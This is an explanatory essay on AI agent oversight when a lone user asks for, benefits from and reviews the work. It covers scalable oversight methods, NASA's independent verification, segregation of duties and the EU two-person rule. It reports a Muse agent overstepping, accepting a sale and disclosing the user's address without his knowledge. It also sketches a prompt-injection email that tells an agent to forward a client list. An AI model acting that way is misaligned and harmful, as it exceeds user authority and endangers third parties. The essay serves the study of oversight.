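# Overseeing AI agents when one person is the user, the beneficiary and the reviewer

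## One person in three roles

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, such as sending an email, paying a bill or changing a piece of software. Overseeing an agent means noticing when it does something wrong, and stopping or undoing it in time. Many established methods rely on several people. One asks for the work, another checks it, and a third may attack the system to find its faults. European Union law requires two people to confirm the match for certain biometric identifications. But many agents are overseen only by a lone user, meaning one person who gives the task, gains from the result and is the only human who checks it. How much protection remains depends partly on how people behave when they review their own affairs, and partly on what the agent or its vendor can provide in place of a second person.

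### A freelancer and her agent

Suppose a self-employed web designer connects an agent to her email, her business payment card and the code of the sites she maintains. On Monday morning she tells it to clear her inbox, pay any bills that are due and repair the checkout page of a client's online shop, which has been failing since Friday. An hour later the agent sends a message to her phone asking her to approve three actions: paying an $84 hosting bill, emailing the client a promise that the repair will be live by evening, and publishing about four hundred changed lines of code.

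She checks the bill in a few seconds because she recognises the company and the amount. She reads the email and allows it. Checking the code properly would take the afternoon, the client is waiting, and she cannot send her own invoice until the page works. She tries a test purchase, it goes through, and she taps "allow". She has not noticed that the new code writes every customer's name and home address to a file that anyone can open by guessing its web address.

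The example is invented, but its tasks are ordinary. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton's agent drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and researching city websites. OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, suggests using the agents to build a website for a side business and then to keep looking for customers.

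The designer holds three roles here. As delegator, she gives the agent its task and decides what it may access or change. As beneficiary, she gains if the task gets done. As auditor, she judges whether the work was acceptable. In a larger firm, different people would often hold these roles. A manager might ask for the repair, the owners would collect the fee, and another engineer would read the code before it goes live.

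For much of what a personal agent does, one person can hold all three roles without a problem, and this may even be the best arrangement. Nobody can judge better than the designer whether the hosting bill was hers, and she loses the money if she pays it twice. The code is different because a bad verdict on it mostly harms the shop's customers. They are third parties, meaning people who are affected by an agent's action but are neither its user nor its vendor. They did not choose the agent, it does not ask them for permission, and they will probably never hear that anyone made a decision.

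Third parties are involved well before anything goes wrong. Grantham-Philips (2026) interviewed Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Rivera points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to it.

### Agents, prompts and help with judging

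Agents run on the same language models as chatbots, but in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. This can continue while the user does something else. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare how a chatbot and an agent handle a request to fix a bug. The chatbot returns a correction for the user to inspect. The agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and commits the result under the user's credentials, with few points at which anyone checks its work.

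An approval prompt restores one of those points by asking the user to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. When Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes. The user can grant permission for a single transaction, a service or a period of time, and can let the agent read email without letting it send any. Sensitive steps such as purchases need approval, while low-risk actions that the user has already authorised go ahead.

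Meta does not ask users to approve everything because, its executives told Axios, people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively. This decline in attention as a person answers many prompts is called approval fatigue. Asking less often also has a drawback, because a standing permission covers situations that the user has not yet imagined.

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb later traced the disclosure of his address to an "always allow" permission from when he first connected the agent. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing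 the address. Robb had done his auditing at set-up, before there was an offer to audit. Whether the result was overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, depends on whether one goes by the setting or by what Robb thought it meant. It also affected a third party, the buyer, who crossed the city relying on messages written by Muse.

Prompts give a user the chance to judge an agent's work but do not make judging it easier. Scalable oversight methods aim to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them, in the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out. This kind of help could be useful to the designer with four hundred lines of code to review, but it would not make her any less keen to send the invoice.

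Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its faults. A red team might send the designer's agent an email with hidden instructions to forward her client list, to see whether the agent complies. Companies often give this work to people who did not build the system. The designer could do it herself, but she would have to use her own evening to test a set-up that she chose and would rather not change.

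### Three kinds of independence

People usually say that a second person would add independence, but the word covers several things, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

A second reviewer's errors are independent if they do not tend to fall on the same cases as the first reviewer's. A friend who works in payment security would probably catch the exposed file, but a friend who learned web design on the same course as the designer might test the checkout page, see it work and pass it too.

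Independent interest means that the reviewer neither gains nor loses from the verdict. The designer loses most of a day's income if she says no. Even with the expertise to find the fault, she could decide, with the client waiting, that the test purchase was enough.

A reviewer has independent authority if the person under review cannot overrule, dismiss or switch off the reviewer. The friend from payment security may be right and may have nothing at stake, but he lacks this authority because the designer can publish over his objections.

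A lone user's independence as a reviewer depends on whose work she is reviewing. She is fairly independent of the agent, because she can refuse its requests or disconnect it, and her mistakes are likely to differ from those of a language model. But no one else checks the instruction she wrote, the permissions she granted or the risks she is willing to let strangers bear.

### How NASA separates reviewers from developers

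Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a group other than the developers checks whether software conforms to its specification and whether it solves the right problem. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions of verification and validation from the IEEE 1012 standard and cites it for much of its guidance. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a page of the agency's software handbook, argues that a development team cannot be completely objective about its own work and that adding more people to the team does not help. It also reproduces NASA's software assurance standard, which defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. These correspond only loosely to independent errors, authority and interest.

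NASA's rule of technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in developing the system, so that they can catch what the developers overlooked. This makes it most similar to independent errors, which concerns whether reviewers make the same mistakes as developers. But the rule only governs who the reviewers are, and someone who never worked on a project can still miss the same problems as its developers. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) recognised part of this problem. It called for reviewers to have their own test tools, and for extra testing of any tools they shared with the developers, in case a shared tool hid an error from both groups.

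Financial independence puts control of the reviewers' budget outside the development organisation, so developers can't use money to pressure the reviewers. Independent interest requires more than that. Nobody is pressuring the designer, but she wants the client to pay her, and no rule about who controls the review budget would change that. Control of the budget also affects the reviewers' authority, because anyone who can divert their funds can end the review, a danger the National Research Council identifies.

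Under managerial independence, the reviewers belong to a different organisation, decide for themselves what to examine and when, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. This does not give them authority over the outcome. The customer, usually NASA itself, still decides how much software risk to accept and can proceed despite a warning.

A lone user has little freedom to choose what to examine. NASA's reviewers are far fewer than the developers and cannot look at everything, so they rank the risks and choose which to examine. A Muse user also sees only a selection, but Sentinel selects it. She can tighten the permissions and read the record of what the agent has done, but in the moment she judges only what reaches her screen.

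Independence also comes in degrees. The National Research Council described four arrangements then in use:

- In classical IV&V, the reviewers are separate in all three respects. For the Trident submarine programme, one Navy laboratory developed the software and another checked it.
- In modified IV&V, a separate company does the checking but takes its direction and money from the same organisation as the developers.
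- Internal IV&V stays within the developer's company, under different managers.
- In embedded IV&V, reviewers work alongside the developers and report to the same level of management. None of the three parameters is present, and whatever independence remains comes from the reviewers' own diligence and integrity.

A lone user is a step beyond embedded review, since even there the reviewers and the developers are different people.

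However, the Air Force told the Council's committee that the further its reviewers were from day-to-day development, the longer their findings took to come back. It still thought the reviews were worthwhile because they caught errors that would otherwise have been missed and because developers worked more carefully when a capable team was watching. The trade-off may be different for someone whose agent finishes a repair in an hour and whose outside reviewer would need two days.

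### How many people work this way

Nobody appears to have counted lone users directly. The figures for three personal agents give some idea of how many there are, although each figure measures something different.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma and colleagues note that it came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. Reddit activity is a better indication of use. The researchers found about 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that matched OpenClaw's current or earlier names, and they classed some 187,000 of these as first-hand accounts of using the agent or trying to, though one person can write many such accounts.

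Muse has grown faster. On 21 October 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Zuckerberg put daily users at about a quarter of that number, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from some weeks after the launch showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

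Dots, OpenAI's agents inside ChatGPT, have no published user count. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on what the user connects. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), but many of them will never switch on a Dot. Some who do will work in companies where a colleague or a security team also checks what the agent does, so they will not be its only reviewers.

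### A vendor's product or one's own machine

Muse and OpenClaw can both leave one human in charge, but Muse operates within a company's systems. According to Meta (2026), Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, and nothing it does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel is an automated action check, a separate model or system that allows or blocks each proposed action. It has some independent authority because the user did not build it and it can block an action before she sees it.

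Whether Meta has an independent interest is more doubtful. Meta plans to take a share of the purchases people make through Muse, so it gains when transactions go through. It could also lose customers and reputation when they go badly, and which incentive is stronger probably depends on the kind of mistake. Meta may also become less able to see the agent's work. It promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key and the company cannot read what is on the machine. Sentinel could presumably still run there, but Meta's staff could not examine the record after an accident unless the user shared it.

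The person who installs OpenClaw also decides what the agent can reach, what it records and when it has to ask for approval. The company that supplies the underlying language model may refuse some requests, but it does not control the computer on which the agent acts. If the web designer found the approval prompts tiresome, she could turn them off, and nobody would be in a position to object. People who run OpenClaw seem to find supervising it difficult. In the 73,093 Reddit posts that Ma and colleagues analysed, users usually got what they cared about when they described the agent's output, but mostly did not when they described supervising it. A language model did most of the coding of the posts, and people who post about supervision may be the ones having trouble with it, so the result is better evidence of what users find difficult than of how common the difficulty is.

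## What published oversight designs assume about reviewers

Researchers devised scalable oversight for problems much like the web designer's four hundred lines of code. Most later methods draw on three proposals that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2018, and on a way of testing such methods that a team at Anthropic first tried in 2022. The three proposals are ways of training a model. The judge gives verdicts before the product exists, and those verdicts shape how the model behaves for everyone who later uses it, so it matters who the judge is and what the judge wants.

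### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge then picks a winner, for instance the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each system learns to maximize its chance of winning. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

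"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of two systems debating where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, once neither side can add anything that would change her mind, rather than compare all the world's destinations. Because she is the one going on holiday, she is user, beneficiary and reviewer at once. Combining the roles does no harm here, because the right answer is whatever suits her.

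The theory behind debate also needs only one judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H, that can do only a modest amount of checking. If a system proposes a solution x to a question q and H checks it, the method can settle whether there is an x that H accepts. If an opponent may answer with an objection y, the method can settle whether there is an x that H accepts whatever the objection (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each further exchange adds another layer to this formula. When the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. However, H is a fixed function, so its verdict does not depend on who stands to gain.

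In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier, not a person. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to the classifier. One program had to defend a wrong digit that it named in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the programs chose the six. In an informal version with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. That version needs three people, because the judge must not know the answer.

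Irving and colleagues suggest adding judges only as a remedy for belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by how well its conclusion fits what they already think. They worry that judges may have this bias, and propose taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, or teaching people to judge.

A judge may also disregard a flaw because she gains from one of the verdicts. The designer could learn of the exposed file from a debate and still rule for publishing because she wants to send her invoice. If judges often ruled that way during training, the systems would presumably learn that raising such flaws loses debates. The bias could also spread to debates that no person judges, because Irving and colleagues expect human time to run short and would use a model that predicts the judges' verdicts to decide most debates.

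### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method that starts with one human expert and a model in training. The expert receives a question too hard to answer alone, asks the model a series of sub-questions, and combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict these joint answers, which improve as the model does. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate the expert's choices and generates most of the training data.

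If all goes well, the finished model approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H". H is one person, so the copies have the same blind spots and their errors are not independent.

The copies also have the same values. Christiano and colleagues explain that nothing outside the process defines a good answer, and that the goal is implicit in how the expert combines the pieces. In their example, an expert comparing two transit system designs might ask what each would cost, what could go wrong and which groups of passengers each would serve badly. The expert then has to decide which risks are acceptable. People who live beside the line count only if the expert thinks to ask about them. The researchers say one advantage over human teams is that nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences among the copies. This makes the work easier to coordinate, but a second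 human reviewer is valuable partly because her preferences may conflict with the first one's.

In Christiano and colleagues' design, another person, the system's designer, chooses the questions on which X practises. The range must be wide enough to include the sub-questions the expert will ask. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and needed the program's help with between 6,000 and 24,000 steps per puzzle. The researchers note that this does not show whether people can break real tasks into parts. The experiments also did not test whether someone with a stake in the answer would do so fairly.

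### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes the design that comes closest to the case of a lone user. A user rates what an agent does, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. When the results become too hard for the user to rate alone, she gets help from an agent she has already trained in the same way on a simpler task. To train an agent that writes novels, for example, she might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each new agent can then help her judge a more capable one.

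Recursive reward modeling, in which earlier AI assistants help the user evaluate later ones, depends on evaluating work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether early assistants' mistakes grow as later assistants build on their work. They also note that the user does a smaller share of the evaluating each round, so she relies increasingly on assistants whose work she once checked.

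The paper is concerned with aligning "a single agent to a single user". It sets aside whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and when the agent should disobey. By that standard, the designer's agent was misaligned because she did not want the addresses exposed. If she had known about the file and not minded, the agent would have counted as aligned, but the shop's customers would have been no safer. Having only one user therefore removes nobody from this oversight design, which never included the customers.

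### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way of testing oversight methods that requires different people to supervise the model and to grade its work. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. Non-experts then use the oversight method being tested to try to get correct work out of the model, without help from the experts. The experts then grade the result. If a method keeps passing, people might one day trust it on tasks that no expert can grade.

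In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which the correct answers from two existing datasets stood in for the experts. A data-labelling company recruited ten people. Five answered exam questions on many subjects, and the other five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. The researchers left out one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the others and so hardly counted as a non-expert. The rest could question an error-prone chatbot in any way they liked.

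| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the model added 18 points on one task and 28 on the other. Pooling four people's answers, weighted by confidence, added about another 3 and 9 points. With only a hundred questions per task, the smaller of these gains could easily be due to chance. So for questions with one clear answer, a lone reviewer with a good assistant may already get most of the benefit.

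Unlike a lone user, the participants earned at least $20 an hour whether or not they were right, and no answer paid better than another. Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts in such tests as lacking skills or knowledge but "well aligned", so the design assumes they act in good faith.

The answer key also mattered. Access to the model raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On those where the pooled vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the vote was right 81% of the time. Someone without the key could not have seen that gap. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The designer gets no such feedback on her checkout page unless a customer complains or someone finds the file.

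### Whether these methods need many people

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write that current protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each part of a task, and they treat this assumption as a problem. The 2018 papers fit this description, with one judge, one expert and one user rather than a crowd of human judges. The 2026 paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and its authors include Geoffrey Irving, who was also the lead author of the debate proposal.

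Bowkis and colleagues doubt the assumption of correctness. They write about using AI agents to research whether more advanced AI is safe. One of their examples is how much a particular experiment reveals about whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about that, and splitting the question up leaves smaller questions that still call for judgement. Splitting helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how often that is true.

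Bowkis and colleagues think that carefully selecting and training judges could help, as could structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, then revise their answers after seeing the others'. But they expect such measures to fall short on the hardest questions, and they warn that human reviewers share systematic biases.

The objection is therefore mostly wrong about the judging, but partly right about the work that supports it. In the published designs, other people rate the outputs used to train the model, supply the correct answers that show whether a method works, and choose what to test. A lone user benefits from the raters' work when she buys a finished product, but nobody supplies the correct answers for her tasks, and she decides what to test.

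### Red teams and outside assessors

Red-teaming seems to need at least an attacker and a defender, but some of the attacking can be automated. Leike and colleagues suggest training agents to look for weaknesses in the model that predicts the user's ratings. The user then reviews the failures these agents find and adds them to the training data. One person could run this whole process, though she would also decide which discoveries count as failures.

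Other exercises need two groups. Bowkis and colleagues propose having a red team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while a blue team tries to find them with AI help. Someone who planted the errors could not fairly test whether she would notice them.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A colleague from another team is therefore enough. This should help make the reviewer's errors independent of the developers', but should do less to separate their interests, because they share an employer that wants to sell the product. The framework also recommends consulting affected communities when an organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary.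 That could bring in third parties, although the organisation decides when to consult them.

Leike and colleagues go further with "safety certificates", evidence that could persuade an outsider to trust a system. One form is a score on a set of tests that the outsider keeps secret so that the developer cannot tune the system to pass them. If the designer wrote such tests for her own set-up, she would know what they contained and could drop any that the agent kept failing.

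### Segregation of duties in security standards

Segregation of duties deals more directly with people who might gain from a bad decision. It divides a sensitive process so that nobody can both carry out a step and approve it. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. This protects against fraud as well as mistakes, even if the two employees are equally skilled.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, includes a reference control that calls for organisations to segregate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, accepts that small organisations may find this difficult. It advises them to apply the principle as far as they can, and to consider monitoring, audit trails and management supervision where they can't.

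The approach in SOC 2 is similar. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The guidance accompanying the criteria calls for management to separate incompatible duties, or find alternative controls where separation is impractical.

Someone who runs a business alone can still keep an audit trail, but they have to supervise themselves. Even if their records are perfect, they may be the only person who ever reads them.

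An agent may not restore the separation between author and approver, even though it writes the code and the designer approves it. The agent may act under her credentials, so a record of who changed the site could name her as both.

### An approval rule that lapses for one author

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) is a specification for collections of documents that AI agents consult, such as company policies. It spells out what changes when there is only one author, and gives each collection one of two modes. In "governed" mode, every new document starts as a draft, and agents cannot use it until someone other than its author approves it. Even a person with full reviewing rights cannot approve a version they wrote. The software enforces this rule when a document changes status, so nobody can get around it by altering the user interface.

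In the default "ungoverned" mode, agents can use a new document as soon as it exists. Sulpovar and colleagues consider this appropriate for personal collections, prototypes, single-author research, and other cases where the same person writes and uses the documents.

That reasoning works as long as the consequences affect only the author. Suppose the designer keeps her prices in such a collection and forgets to update them. She is both author and user, but her agent may quote an old price to a client.

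The software still keeps its records in ungoverned mode. It computes a digital fingerprint for each version from its content, author, date and place in the sequence, and links it to the earlier fingerprints, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. A separate log records which version an agent read. The designer could use these records to find out why the client received the wrong price, but only after the agent had sent it.

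Switching between the two modes takes a one-line change to the settings, so someone who controls those settings can presumably turn governed mode off whenever it becomes inconvenient. Governed mode also has limits in a larger organisation, since Sulpovar and colleagues do not claim to protect against a reviewer who approves misinformation. Their experiments compared ways of selecting documents for an agent and did not measure how many errors a second approver catches.

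### The two-person rule in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a second person in one narrow case. *Article 14*, its provision on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk AI system's limits, override its output and stop it. One competent overseer could meet all of these requirements. Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The organisation or person using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

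The paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the requirement where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could do particular harm to someone who has no say in how the system works.

*Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the rule on the grounds that a wrong match can have serious consequences. It allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it suggests that recording the two checks automatically may be enough. The rule therefore relies mainly on the two people making their errors independently. Each also has some independent authority, because either can block action by refusing to confirm. Neither has to be disinterested, and two colleagues may be equally keen to close a case.

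The rule will take effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other requirements for this category of high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed those requirements, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The Act places the two-person duty on the "deployer". The definition, reproduced in an annotated edition of *Article 14*, covers a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The web designer would count because she uses her agent for work. Someone who lets an agent sell a used keyboard from home probably would not. The provider of a high-risk system must still design it so that people can oversee it, whoever the user is.

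In practice, the exclusion may matter less than the rule's narrow scope, since paying bills and repairing a checkout page do not involve biometric identification. A sole trader who used a biometric identification system at work, outside the excepted areas, would have to find a second person before acting on a match.

The table below compares the designs by how many people they need and what happens when only one is available.

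| Design | Distinct people required | Independence relied on | What is lost with a lone user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One judge; the debaters are AI systems | The debaters have opposed interests, and the judge has none in the verdict | Assurance that the judge will act on a flaw once she has heard about it |
| Amplification | One expert, plus a designer who chooses the practice questions | Independent interest, taken for granted in the expert | Anyone who might ask what the expert left out |
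| Recursive reward modelling | One user | None, because the user's intentions set the standard | Nothing that the design provided; third parties had no place in it |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts, researchers, and experts or an answer key | Independent errors and independent interest | The means of finding out whether the oversight worked |
| Red-teaming and outside assessment | An attacker or assessor who did not develop the system | Independent errors, and independent interest if the assessor is an outsider | Attacks she would not think of, and tests she cannot see or drop |
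| Segregation of duties (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2) | One person to act and another to approve | Independent authority | The second approval; the audit trail can remain |
| ContextNest in governed mode | An author and a different approver | Independent authority | The approval step; the version history and access log remain |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people who verify a match separately | Independent errors and some independent authority | The right to act on the match, where the rule applies |

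## What a second reviewer adds in theory

The EU's two-person rule is useful only if two people rarely make the same mistake about the same face. Probability theory can quantify that benefit, but only for honest mistakes. Other models have to cover a reviewer who sees a fault and gains by letting it through, or one who can cancel the check.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of faults and their errors are independent, both miss a given fault with probability m². *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who detects 70% of faulty components. A second inspector who is equally good and fully independent raises the detection rate to 91%, and a third raises it to 97.3%.

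Most reviewers' errors overlap to some extent. To allow for this, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has mean m and variance m(1−m). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both reviewers miss, minus m², and the error correlation r is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

chance that both miss = m² + r·m(1−m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults (m = 0.3), both miss 9% of faults when their errors are independent (r = 0), 21.6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and 30% when it is 1. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 30. A colleague catches 21 of those when r is 0, about 8 when r is 0.6, and none when r is 1.

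Nuclear engineers have long used an equivalent formula. In a 1983 method called THERP, the chance that a second action fails after a first has failed is a + (1−a)k, where k is the second action's usual failure rate and a is the degree of dependence. If both actions have the same failure rate, multiplying by the chance of the first failure gives the formula above, with a in place of r. The standard values of a in THERP are 0, 5, 14.3, 50 and 100%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these values never had a documented technical basis. Their own preliminary estimates of a, for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about two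 separate people. They are still a reason not to assume a low r without evidence.

Two reviewers who have never met can still have correlated errors, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are obscure and each misses 50%. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but 13% of faults get past both reviewers, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent, which makes r about 0.19. The web designer's exposed file is an obscure fault for anyone who tests the checkout page and sees it work.

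Reviewers' mistakes can also be negatively correlated, which is better than independence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Ladha showing that groups can judge better when their members tend to make different mistakes. A designer who checks only whether the shop works may benefit most from a colleague who checks only where the data goes. A more skilled reviewer also helps, even when the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. If a security specialist misses 10% of faults, and the designer would have missed all of those too, the pair misses only 10%. That is nearly as good as adding an independent reviewer as skilled as the designer.

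All of this concerns independent errors. The formula doesn't account for a reviewer who notices the fault and approves anyway, or one who objects and is overruled.

### Larger panels

When several reviewers vote, overlap quickly reduces the value of adding more. The average of n independent verdicts has 1/n of the variance of a single verdict. If every pair of reviewers has the same error correlation r, the fraction is (1 + (n−1)r)/n instead. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally reliable:

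effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Five reviewers with r at 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is 2 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put a panel of ten at about 3.5.

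The formula applies when reviewers are about equally accurate, every pair is about equally correlated, and the group averages its verdicts or votes. It describes the spread of the votes, so finding the chance of a correct majority takes another step. For this step, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for small groups.

With three or more reviewers, the correlation between each pair's errors also doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same fault. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all faults, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. If all three are fully independent, 12.5% of faults get past all of them. But with the same pairwise correlations, that share could be as low as 0% or as high as 25%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* credits Kaniovski with the general point that groups with identical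 pairwise correlations can differ widely in accuracy.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose the designer reads all four hundred lines of code and correctly estimates a 5% chance of a leak that would do $1,000 of harm. Publishing today is worth $30 to her. The expected harm is $50, so she should not publish. But if 60% of the harm would fall on the shop's customers, her share is $20. If she counts only her own losses, she gains $10 by approving.

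In general, a user who thinks this way approves whenever (1−s)·q·H is less than b, where H is the harm, q its probability, s the share that falls on others and b her benefit. With the designer's figures, she approves whenever others would bear more than 40% of the harm. Paying closer attention improves her estimate of q but does not change s. It can even lead her to approve something she would otherwise have refused. If she had carelessly put the risk at 10%, her share of the expected harm would have been $40, and she would have said no.

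The split also affects how carefully she reviews the work. Suppose an afternoon of reading would let her fix enough to cut the risk from 5% to 1%. That would prevent $40 of expected harm, but only $16 of it would be hers. If her afternoon is worth $25, she will skip the reading, although it would be worth doing if she counted everyone's losses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing consequences. Better tools could lighten that workload, but the designer would still have too little reason to protect her customers.

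Most people do care somewhat about strangers. The designer would refuse if she gave her customers' losses more than a third of the weight she gives her own, or if she expected to have to compensate them for more than a third of what they lost. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Making the decision-maker liable for it is one of the usual remedies, as is regulation.

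A second reviewer with the same stake would not help. If the designer had a business partner in the same position, both could read the code perfectly and still approve it. A friend with no stake would not have that reason to approve, but would also have no financial reason to spend an afternoon on the code. This model concerns independent interest, and it assumes that everyone estimates the risk correctly and that a refusal is final.

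### Random checks

Someone with a conflict of interest may still behave well if an outsider might check. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, a person weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. The designer gains $10 by approving the risky code. If an outsider inspects one approval in five and always recognises a bad one, any penalty above $50 should deter her.

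A user who reviews her own agent's work cannot run random checks on herself. If she sets the probability of a check, she can make it zero in a busy week, and if she sets the penalty for a bad approval, she can let herself off. She could give a friend $100 and tell him to keep it if he finds a bad approval, but that works only if she cannot demand the money back. Random checks therefore depend on someone whose authority is independent of hers. The simple model also assumes that this inspector is competent and willing to report what he finds.

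Inspectors miss things. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three years. The book recommends improving detection or choosing the controls better, rather than adding auditors. The 69% figure holds only if each audit is a fresh chance to recognise the problem. If an auditor who misses a deficiency once would miss it every time, the chance falls to about 63%.

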